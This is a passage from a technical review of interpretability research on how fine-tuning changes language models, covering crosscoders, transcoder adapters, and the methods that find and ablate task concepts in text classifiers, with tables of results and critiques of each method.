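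Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten models, designated shared features for six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active features for four. The team also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check that the method does not find differences where none exist. For this they used a simpler relative norm, one length divided by the sum of both, so 0.5 means equal lengths. Every non-shared feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

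These results show that a BatchTopK crosscoder can miss a change that clearly affects behaviour, so the zeros in the medical and reasoning comparisons are not good evidence that there are no new features. Delta-Crosscoder got a perfect score for finding at least one relevant feature per model, but that does not show that it finds them all.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares unrelated models with a different method, the dedicated feature crosscoder. Before training, the features are divided into three fixed groups: one for model A, one for model B and one for both. A feature in the first group has no direction in model B, so training does not push it to explain model B as well.

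In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than the other crosscoders but usually produced more false ones. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with 5 percent partitions for exclusive features, it found a Qwen feature that controlled support for Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The Qwen feature appeared in every run, but the Llama feature was missing from some. Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

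Dedicated features are useful for finding candidate new concepts but poor for counting them, because researchers choose the size of each group in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that the method can work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In their early experiments, this comparison produced mirrored features in the two exclusive groups.

### Old concepts in new contexts

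Even a feature that passes all these tests may not be a new concept. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, so one feature can't describe a concept that the two models represent in the same direction but on different tokens. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features in their standard crosscoder, each with one base-only and one fine-tuned-only feature, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 percent of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. For these pairs, fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses a concept and left the concept much as it was. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their improved crosscoder can't distinguish such a change from a new concept either.

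The same could happen in a sentiment classifier if fine-tuning spread the base model's representation of praise to words like "the" and "of" in favourable reviews. A crosscoder might then learn a feature for praise that appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. The direction would already exist in the base model, and only its use on those tokens would be new.

Conversely, a new direction may not be a new concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still encode information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions, even though it has no direct linear equivalent of their Qwen feature.

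Kassem and colleagues tested whether directions found after fine-tuning also work in the base model. The outputs of one fine-tuned model supported the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model's outputs correctly contradicted this claim, but supported it once the team added the corresponding direction to the model's representations. Directions for harmful advice had a similar effect, and the team concluded that the base model already had this capability in an inactive form.

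This conclusion is plausible for harmful advice, which is common in pre-training text, but less so for the oven temperature. Adding a direction supplies outside information, which the base model's later layers only have to be able to use. If this works, it shows that the two models have compatible representations, as Prakash and colleagues found when they moved attention outputs between models. It doesn't show that the base model would produce the direction by itself. The direction from a model trained to prefer cats worked less well. Adding it to the base model produced text expressing affection for several animals, including dogs and elephants.

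Following features through training would show more directly where they come from. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, so that each final feature has a known starting point. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across snapshots of pre-training. Adding snapshots from fine-tuning would show whether a task feature first appears then or during pre-training.

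### What reasoning training changes

Hu and colleagues come closest to sorting the effects of fine-tuning into linguistic and task-specific ones. Their transcoder adapters model changes in computation rather than in representations. They focus on the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. If h is the input to a block, the adapted model computes

h + MLP_base(h) + T(h)

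where MLP_base is the block from the base model and T is a small network with sparse features. The attention components come from the fine-tuned model. Since MLP_base is frozen, T has to account for what fine-tuning changed in the block.

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The two models' most likely next tokens differed in 39.2 percent of cases. Using the fine-tuned attention components with the base model's MLP blocks reduced this to 28.5 percent. Adding the sparsest adapter, with an average of 0.1 active features per token, reduced it to 13.6 percent, and adding the densest, with about 10, reduced it to 9.2 percent. The change is thus much simpler to describe than the full computation of an MLP block, for which transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features.

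The team then had a language model sort the features of an adapter with 1.4 active features per token. "General language" covered punctuation, conjunctions, pronouns and connecting words such as "therefore". "Subject matter" covered mathematics, science and code, and "reasoning" covered habits such as hesitating, checking and correcting oneself. The table also shows the effect of removing each group from the adapted model. Before any removal, the model averaged 55.2 percent accuracy on four benchmarks and 7,216 tokens per answer.

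| Group | Number of features | Approximate share | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 84,700 | 48% | −2.7 | −2,240 |
| Subject matter | 64,500 | 37% | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| Reasoning | 16,200 | 9% | −2.9 | −4,422 |

Only about a tenth of the features concern the behaviour that distinguishes a reasoning model, while nearly half concern general language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning adds a separate set of task concepts and leaves the way the model processes language unchanged. The general language features also matter for the task, since removing them reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the reasoning features.

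However, the shares don't measure how many concepts are new. Hu and colleagues note that a change in computation may be superficial. For example, the model may write the same information in a slightly rotated direction. They also trained the adapters only on reasoning transcripts about mathematics, code and science, which probably increased the share of subject-matter features.

The boundary between the groups is also imprecise. A feature for an ordinary word counted as a reasoning feature if it was active only in contexts typical of reasoning models. The word "So" was among the tokens most affected by removing the reasoning features, and also by removing the general language features. A word can evidently have both a linguistic and a task-specific role in the same model.

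Hesitation was easier to isolate. Roughly 5,600 features produce it. Some promote words such as "wait" and "but", and the others respond to formatting markers at fixed positions in the chat template. Removing these features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Adding them to the model that had only the fine-tuned attention components restored the full frequency of "wait" and about three-quarters of the answer length. Neither type of feature had much effect without the other.

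### From chat models to classifiers

The crosscoder studies compare models that learned to chat, reason or show an implanted behaviour, and none examines a sentiment or topic classifier. Durrani and colleagues counted how many clusters match a linguistic category and how many follow a label, but the crosscoder studies don't do this for features. They are better evidence about how to recognise a new feature than about whether a classifier's "positive" feature is new.

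Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's representations with the chat model's only at the markers between turns. This reproduced the chat model's behaviour at least as well as using the half of the candidate features most specific to the chat model. CLS in BERT is also a special token with little meaning before fine-tuning, so the clearest new features in a sentiment classifier may be there. Features on ordinary words may more often be existing concepts that fine-tuning has strengthened or extended to other tokens. Researchers could test this by training a crosscoder on the original BERT and a version fine-tuned for sentiment, then checking every feature found only in the fine-tuned version against both the linguistic categories and the sentiment labels, separately for CLS and for ordinary words.

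## Can task-specific concepts be isolated, and do they drive predictions?

A concept can correlate closely with a task's labels and still have no effect on the model's output. To test whether a classifier uses a concept, researchers have to remove it from the model's representations and check whether the predictions change. Durrani and colleagues put single words in front of sentences, which could not show whether the classifier used a concept because it edited the input and not the representations. Several teams have since built methods that extract the concepts behind a classifier's predictions and test them by ablation.

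### Explaining predictions with clusters

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* introduced a method called LACOAT in 2024. It has four modules:

1. ConceptDiscoverer clusters the representations of the training data at each layer with Ward's method.
2. PredictionAttributor finds the tokens that contributed most to a prediction. It uses integrated gradients, which measures how the output responds as the input changes gradually from zero to its actual value, and keeps the top tokens that account for half of the total contribution.
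3. ConceptMapper, a linear classifier, assigns each of these tokens to a cluster.
4. PlausiFyer asks ChatGPT what the text has in common with the cluster, without giving it the model's prediction.

In one example from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for sentiment, the most important word of a negative review belongs in layer 0 to a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, some favourable and some unfavourable. In layer 6, the cluster consists of negative adjectives and adverbs. In layer 12, it consists of whole sentences, represented by their CLS tokens.

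The example shows the most important token at each layer, which in layer 12 is CLS, rather than following one word through the network. The change from words to sentences is therefore partly a change of token, even though it looks like a linguistic concept gradually becoming task-specific. The cluster in layer 6 is also still a group of adjectives and adverbs, so it can be described in both linguistic and task-specific terms.

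In 95 percent of the clusters in RoBERTa's last layer, at least 90 percent of the tokens came from reviews with the same label. The figure was 78 percent for a fine-tuned BERT and 67 percent for the chat version of Llama-2, which the team only prompted. Clusters can therefore match a task's labels even without fine-tuning on that task. Durrani and colleagues found no such clusters in their base models, but those models were not given a prompt specifying the task.

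Four annotators examined the explanations of 50 predictions. They judged the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions were less useful, helping in 17 cases and hindering in 4. In the last layer of BERT, ConceptMapper chose the right cluster for only 68 percent of held-out representations, although the right one was among its top five choices 94 percent of the time.

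### What subtracting a cluster removes

To test whether the clusters affect predictions, the LACOAT team took the most important cluster for each prediction and subtracted its mean from RoBERTa's final CLS representation. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
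| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The subtracted vectors clearly matter for sentiment and toxicity, but the results don't show that each one represents a specific concept. With two equally common labels, a classifier that has lost all its information would be right about half the time and change about half its predictions, which is close to what happened. For sentiment, the most important cluster usually consists of CLS representations, so its mean contains whatever those representations have in common, including anything unrelated to sentiment.

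The random vectors are also a weak control. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04, so subtracting it hardly changes the sentiment of the representation. Subtracting the mean of a different cluster with the same label would better test whether the choice of cluster matters.

The team suspects that the effect on MNLI is small because the task requires reasoning across sentences, which spreads the relevant information over several concepts. That would fit the 2022 study, in which no clusters followed the MNLI labels.

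### Concepts from a codebook

Vector quantization replaces clustering with a learned list of vectors, called a codebook. Each vector in the list is a code, and the tokens that share a code form a latent concept. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses a codebook of 400 codes. In its method, VQLC, an encoder turns a token's last-layer representation h into a vector z, and the nearest code e replaces z:

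e = the code eⱼ with the smallest ‖z − eⱼ‖²

A decoder then rebuilds the original representation from e. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 × ‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt representation. The first term makes the codes preserve information, and the second keeps the encoder's outputs close to them. Each code moves towards a running average of the encoder outputs that share it. Nothing in the loss refers to the task's labels, so if a code follows a label, the link must come from the representations.

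VQLC also needs little memory. With 500,000 tokens it used 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for K-means. LACOAT used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, had earlier used a codebook to connect two layers. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, takes representations from a lower layer and rebuilds those of a higher one, such as layer 12 from layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa. If y is the representation in the higher layer and ŷ is the decoder's attempt to rebuild it, the loss is

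‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1 × ‖z − e‖²

During training, the method picks randomly among the five nearest codes, favoring nearer ones, so that more of the codebook gets used. The decoder also receives the encoder's outputs directly, so the codes don't have to contain everything it needs.

A word's concept can depend on the review around it. In a negative review, "entertainment" went to a code with 91 percent of its tokens from negative reviews, and in a positive review, it went to one with 97 percent from positive reviews. In RoBERTa, 76 percent of the content words that Garg and colleagues tested on film reviews had a different most common code in positive reviews than in negative ones. Some of these differences could be due to chance, especially for rare words, but they are good evidence that concepts on ordinary words partly reflect the sentiment of the whole text.

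But the codes differ in how closely they follow the labels. On average, 69 percent of a code's tokens came from its more common label, compared with 50 percent for random assignment. Garg and colleagues found a notable share of codes whose tokens all came from one label, which would pass the 95 percent threshold that Durrani and colleagues used.

People could use the codes to work out what the model had predicted. Fourteen annotators guessed the model's label for 19 film-review sentences from word clouds alone. They were right 78 percent of the time with word clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54 percent with those from clusters.

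### Accuracy below chance

In their ablation test, Garg and colleagues found the most important token in each text and removed the direction of its code from the text's overall representation. If v is the code and h is the representation, the result is

h′ = h − (h · v ÷ ‖v‖²)v

The test measured the effect on a separate probe, so it does not directly show what happens to the model's own predictions. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell by 93 percent, to 5.9 percent.

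A probe that is wrong 94 percent of the time still separates positive reviews from negative ones, but with the labels reversed. If the ablation had removed the information about sentiment, one would expect the probe to be right about half the time, by guessing.

Suppose, for example, that the first number in a representation is the same for all reviews and the second is positive for favourable reviews. If a favourable review is at (3, 1) and its code is at (3, 2), the formula moves the review to about (0.46, −0.69). An unfavourable review at (3, −1) with a code at (3, −2) moves to (0.46, 0.69). Every prediction is now wrong, yet sentiment is as easy to read from the representations as before. Training a new probe on the changed representations would show whether the information in RoBERTa also survived.

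As a better control than random directions alone, Garg and colleagues also removed the direction of another code in use. This did less damage than removing the right code in 8 of 9 comparisons, so the choice of code usually matters. CLVQ-VAE's advantage over other methods is less consistent. It reduced accuracy the most in only 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, while clustering did so in 3 and three other methods shared the remaining 4.

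### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The VQLC team measured how removing the concept affected the models' own outputs. They removed it from the CLS representation in fine-tuned models, and from the final token's representation in models they only prompted. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence in its prediction, with the share of predictions that changed in brackets. The second column shows how much confidence a completely certain model would lose if it could only guess evenly between the labels.

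| Dataset | Loss from certainty to an even guess | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B-chat, prompted | Qwen2.5-3B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four topics | 0.75 | 0.726 (87.5%) | 0.028 (35.4%) | 0.195 (19.6%) |
| ERASER film reviews, two labels | 0.50 | 0.493 (45.6%) | 0.060 (36.9%) | 0.090 (8.3%) |
| Jigsaw toxicity, two labels | 0.50 | 0.466 (43.6%) | 0.123 (13.6%) | 0.168 (15.8%) |

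RoBERTa's confidence changes are almost as large as a drop from certainty to an even guess. Removing one direction apparently removes nearly all the information the classifier needs to choose a label. The other methods, K-means (0.718) and LACOAT (0.722), have almost the same effect on AG News. This leaves so little room for improvement that the test can hardly show which method finds better concepts in a fine-tuned model.

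One possible explanation for the much smaller changes in Llama and Qwen is that the final token's representation contains much more that is unrelated to the task. A prompted model uses this representation to predict a probability for every token in the vocabulary, while RoBERTa's final CLS representation only has to produce a label, so the differences between labels can dominate it. The average of a group of final-token representations may therefore be a poor guide to the label.

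A low starting confidence could also limit the change, because a model that gives its answer a probability of 0.3 can lose at most 0.3. This may be why more than a third of Llama's AG News predictions changed although its confidence changed by only 0.028 on average. If several labels have similar probabilities, a small shift is enough to put another one first. On film reviews, Llama's share of changed predictions is not much lower than RoBERTa's, so the confidence figures alone exaggerate the difference between the two models.

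The method may also contribute. VQLC averages the encoder's outputs to obtain a concept vector, then removes that vector from the model's original representation. This works well only if the encoder roughly preserves directions, which it may do less well for some models than others.

Prompting can't be the whole explanation, because the results vary between prompted models. On AG News, VQLC changed Qwen3.5-2B's confidence by 0.444, more than twice the change for Qwen2.5-3B. RoBERTa is also much smaller than Llama and has a different design. Applying VQLC to the same Llama model before and after fine-tuning on AG News would separate the effect of fine-tuning from these other differences.

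### General-purpose features

The VQLC team also compared their concepts with features from existing sparse autoencoders, this time in Qwen3.5-2B. They grouped tokens by each token's strongest feature and used each group's average representation as a concept vector. On film reviews, removing this vector changed the model's confidence by 0.058, compared with 0.296 when removing a VQLC concept vector. The gap was smaller on AG News, where the changes were 0.338 for the autoencoder features and 0.444 for VQLC.

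However, VQLC learned its codebook from the same dataset, while the sparse autoencoder was a pre-trained, general-purpose one. The strongest feature on a token may also be unrelated to sentiment. The comparison therefore shows that the strongest general-purpose feature is often a poor guide to a model's prediction, but not that the autoencoder lacks a feature for sentiment.

The method of removing features also affects the results. Setting the five strongest features to zero, instead of removing an average vector, changed confidence on the toxicity task by 0.327, slightly more than the 0.304 for VQLC. In Gemma 3, setting only the strongest feature to zero had a larger effect on AG News than VQLC did (0.197 versus 0.180).

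Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier itself. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a BERT model fine-tuned on AG News. Their tool, SAEfarer, helps users find relevant features among 6,144. For example, it can rank features by how often the model mislabels science and technology articles as "Business" when the feature is active.

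Many of the features are narrower than the four topics. One responds to sports statistics, another to the first number in the score of a game, and others to hostages, Nintendo consoles and emotions in financial news. The feature for the first number in a score resembles the separate clusters for percentages and sums of money that Dalvi and colleagues found in the base version of BERT. It responds to how a number occurs in text, but it is also a good sign that an article is about sport.

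Some features also become less specific when they are weakly active. One feature responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also responds weakly to the word "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the classifier with SAEfarer. They generally liked the tool, but some complained that features were hard to interpret or did not respond as expected to new text. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that the rankings show only correlation. Researchers can use the tool to choose features to test by ablation, but it can't show that the classifier uses them.

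### Reserving features for the task

ClassifSAE, Le Bail and colleagues' method, builds the task into the autoencoder's training. The autoencoder takes only the representation of the token that summarises the text and divides its features into two blocks. A small classifier learns to reproduce the language model's predicted label from the first block alone, while both blocks together rebuild the representation.

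The full loss is

L = 0.01 × L_SAE + 1 × L_class + 0.01 × L_sparse

L_SAE = ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ ‖h − h̄‖² + αL_aux

L_class = −log(probability the small classifier gives to the model's label)

L_sparse = sum, over all features, of their strengths outside the 10 percent of texts where each is strongest

Here ĥ is the rebuilt representation and h̄ is the average representation in a batch of texts. L_aux helps keep features from becoming permanently inactive, and α is its weight. In a batch of 500 texts, each feature can be active in 50 without adding to L_sparse. TopK separately limits each text to 10 active features.

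The loss weights strongly favour predicting the label over reconstruction. Reconstruction error would add only about 0.01 to the loss if the autoencoder always rebuilt the average representation, while the small classifier would add 0.69 if it could only guess between two labels.

Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts per model and dataset and tested them on AG News, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. They removed one concept at a time and measured the flip rate, the share of predictions that changed among texts in which the concept was active. To measure coherence, they used a separate model to compare the meanings of texts that activate the same concept. A coherence of 0 means these texts are no more alike than average for the dataset.

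They compared ClassifSAE with a plain TopK sparse autoencoder and with HI-Concept, a 2024 method. HI-Concept removes random sets of concepts during training and rewards concepts that have a large effect on the prediction. The table shows the flip rate in percent, followed by coherence.

| Model | Plain SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.0 / 0.31 | 9.9 / 0.45 | 29.7 / 0.18 |
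| DeBERTa-v3 | 3.4 / 0.26 | 14.0 / 0.35 | 33.8 / 0.20 |
| Pythia 410M | 2.0 / 0.27 | 14.5 / 0.38 | 16.8 / 0.14 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.3 / 0.22 | 14.9 / 0.40 | 16.8 / 0.11 |
| GPT-J 6B | 9.0 / 0.15 | 12.0 / 0.47 | 26.2 / 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.6 / 0.06 | 11.3 / 0.42 | 16.4 / 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16.0 / 0.07 | 17.6 / 0.37 | 7.3 / 0.10 |

HI-Concept has the highest flip rate for every model except Llama, as expected from its training. But its concepts are active in 39 to 62 percent of texts on average, compared with 8 to 10 percent for ClassifSAE. A concept that is active in half of all film reviews may be nearly equivalent to the label "positive", which would explain both its large effect and its low coherence.

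ClassifSAE's concepts are the most coherent for all seven models. In the smaller models, they also affect predictions much more than the plain autoencoder's concepts do, but the two methods have similar flip rates for Mistral and Llama. For these two models, Le Bail and colleagues kept the weights fixed and trained a sequence of vectors placed before each text. Llama still has ClassifSAE's highest flip rate, so keeping a model's weights fixed does not always reduce the effect of ablation.

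The 20 concepts also contain most of the information needed for the task. When Le Bail and colleagues replaced the original representation with one rebuilt from the first block alone, an average of 96 to 98 percent of the models' predictions stayed the same.

Some of these concepts reveal shortcuts. Pythia 1B classified an article about an Olympic basketball game as "World" instead of "Sports". Two sports concepts were active, but the news agency marker "(AFP) AFP" strongly activated a concept for world news. That marker probably appears often in articles on world affairs. The concept follows the task's label through an article's source rather than its topic.

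### A separation that training imposes

The high share of preserved predictions shows that ClassifSAE's first block is nearly sufficient for the task, and the flip rates show that its concepts affect the output. But because the training procedure creates the two blocks, these results don't show that the language model itself separates task-specific concepts from general linguistic ones.

The same procedure could create a block for almost any property that a classifier can read from the representation. If researchers replaced the sentiment labels with "more than 20 words" and "20 words or fewer", training with the small classifier would favor features that indicate length. The first block would predict length well, but this would not show that the model has a separate part for length.

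The loss also doesn't prevent either block from containing the other's information. Features in the first block can represent grammar as long as they help predict the label, as a feature for adjectives of praise would. The second block can contain information about the label because the loss doesn't penalise this.

Researchers would have to test both blocks for linguistic properties to find out what they contain. Le Bail and colleagues set the features outside the first block to zero in their evaluation and did not examine them for linguistic content. Garg and colleagues and the VQLC team did not match their codes with linguistic categories either. The ablation results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about task concepts but little about whether linguistic information remains when those concepts are removed.

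ClassifSAE would also be of limited use here because it reads only one token per text, and a word's part of speech is mostly encoded in that word's own representation. The properties that Miaschi and colleagues predicted from CLS, such as sentence length and the depth of the grammatical tree, would be a better test for the second block.

### Separate subspaces for syntax and meaning

A stricter test is a double dissociation, in which removing one kind of information harms only the first of two abilities and removing the other kind harms only the second. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measure it with an index:

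index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two side effects

Negative values of the index are set to zero. Suppose removing the task block of a sentiment classifier lowers sentiment accuracy by 40 points and part-of-speech accuracy by 5, while removing the linguistic block lowers part-of-speech accuracy by 50 points and sentiment accuracy by 10. The index is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. It would be zero if removing either block reduced the other ability as much as the one it was meant to remove.

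Saha and colleagues applied this index to small recurrent networks trained on several simple decision tasks. For two unrelated tasks in one type of network, removing sets of neurons gave an index of 0. After a linear transformation of the representation, removing separate subspaces gave 0.47. Two functions can therefore be separable even when they share nearly all their neurons.

The team then looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models, including Pythia 410M. They multiplied each sentence's representation h by a learned matrix Q and split the result into a syntactic block, a semantic block and a remainder. They trained Q on 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same structure but a different meaning. For each block, the training loss is

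−log[exp(s ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of exp(sⱼ ÷ τ) over unrelated sentences)]

Here s is the similarity within that block between the sentence and its partner, sⱼ is the sentence's similarity to unrelated sentence j, and τ is a constant. The partner is the paraphrase for the semantic block and the sentence with the same structure for the syntactic block.

To test the blocks on new sentences, the team had each one find a single correct partner among 70 sentences of the other type. The score for syntax is

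(success of the syntactic block − success of the semantic block) ÷ success of the syntactic block

and the score for meaning is the same with the roles exchanged. The table shows the scores for Pythia 410M when only the nearest sentence counts.

| Transformation | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Any invertible linear transformation within a set limit | 0.94 | 0.66 |

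With the most flexible transformation, the semantic block found the sentence with the same structure only 6 percent as often as the syntactic block did. The separation was less complete for meaning, and the syntactic block found the paraphrase about a third as often as the semantic block did. Since the blocks worked on new sentences, the transformation must have found directions that generalise beyond its training data.

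The training still imposes the division, as in ClassifSAE, because each loss acts on a different block. Saha and colleagues also point out that paraphrases often share many words, which makes the result for meaning less surprising. The semantic block may partly respond to vocabulary instead of meaning. The researchers consider the syntactic result more striking because sentences with the same structure rarely had the same token in the same position. But their published examples repeat "through", "their" and "when", so the syntactic block might rely partly on function words.

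Unlike the test on recurrent networks, the test on language models measures only which sentences each block finds, so it does not show that removing the syntactic block would harm the model's grammar and leave its understanding of meaning intact. Both blocks also concern general linguistic information in models not fine-tuned for classification. The study provides a method for separating a task's labels from grammar, but its results for Pythia do not show that a classifier represents the two separately.
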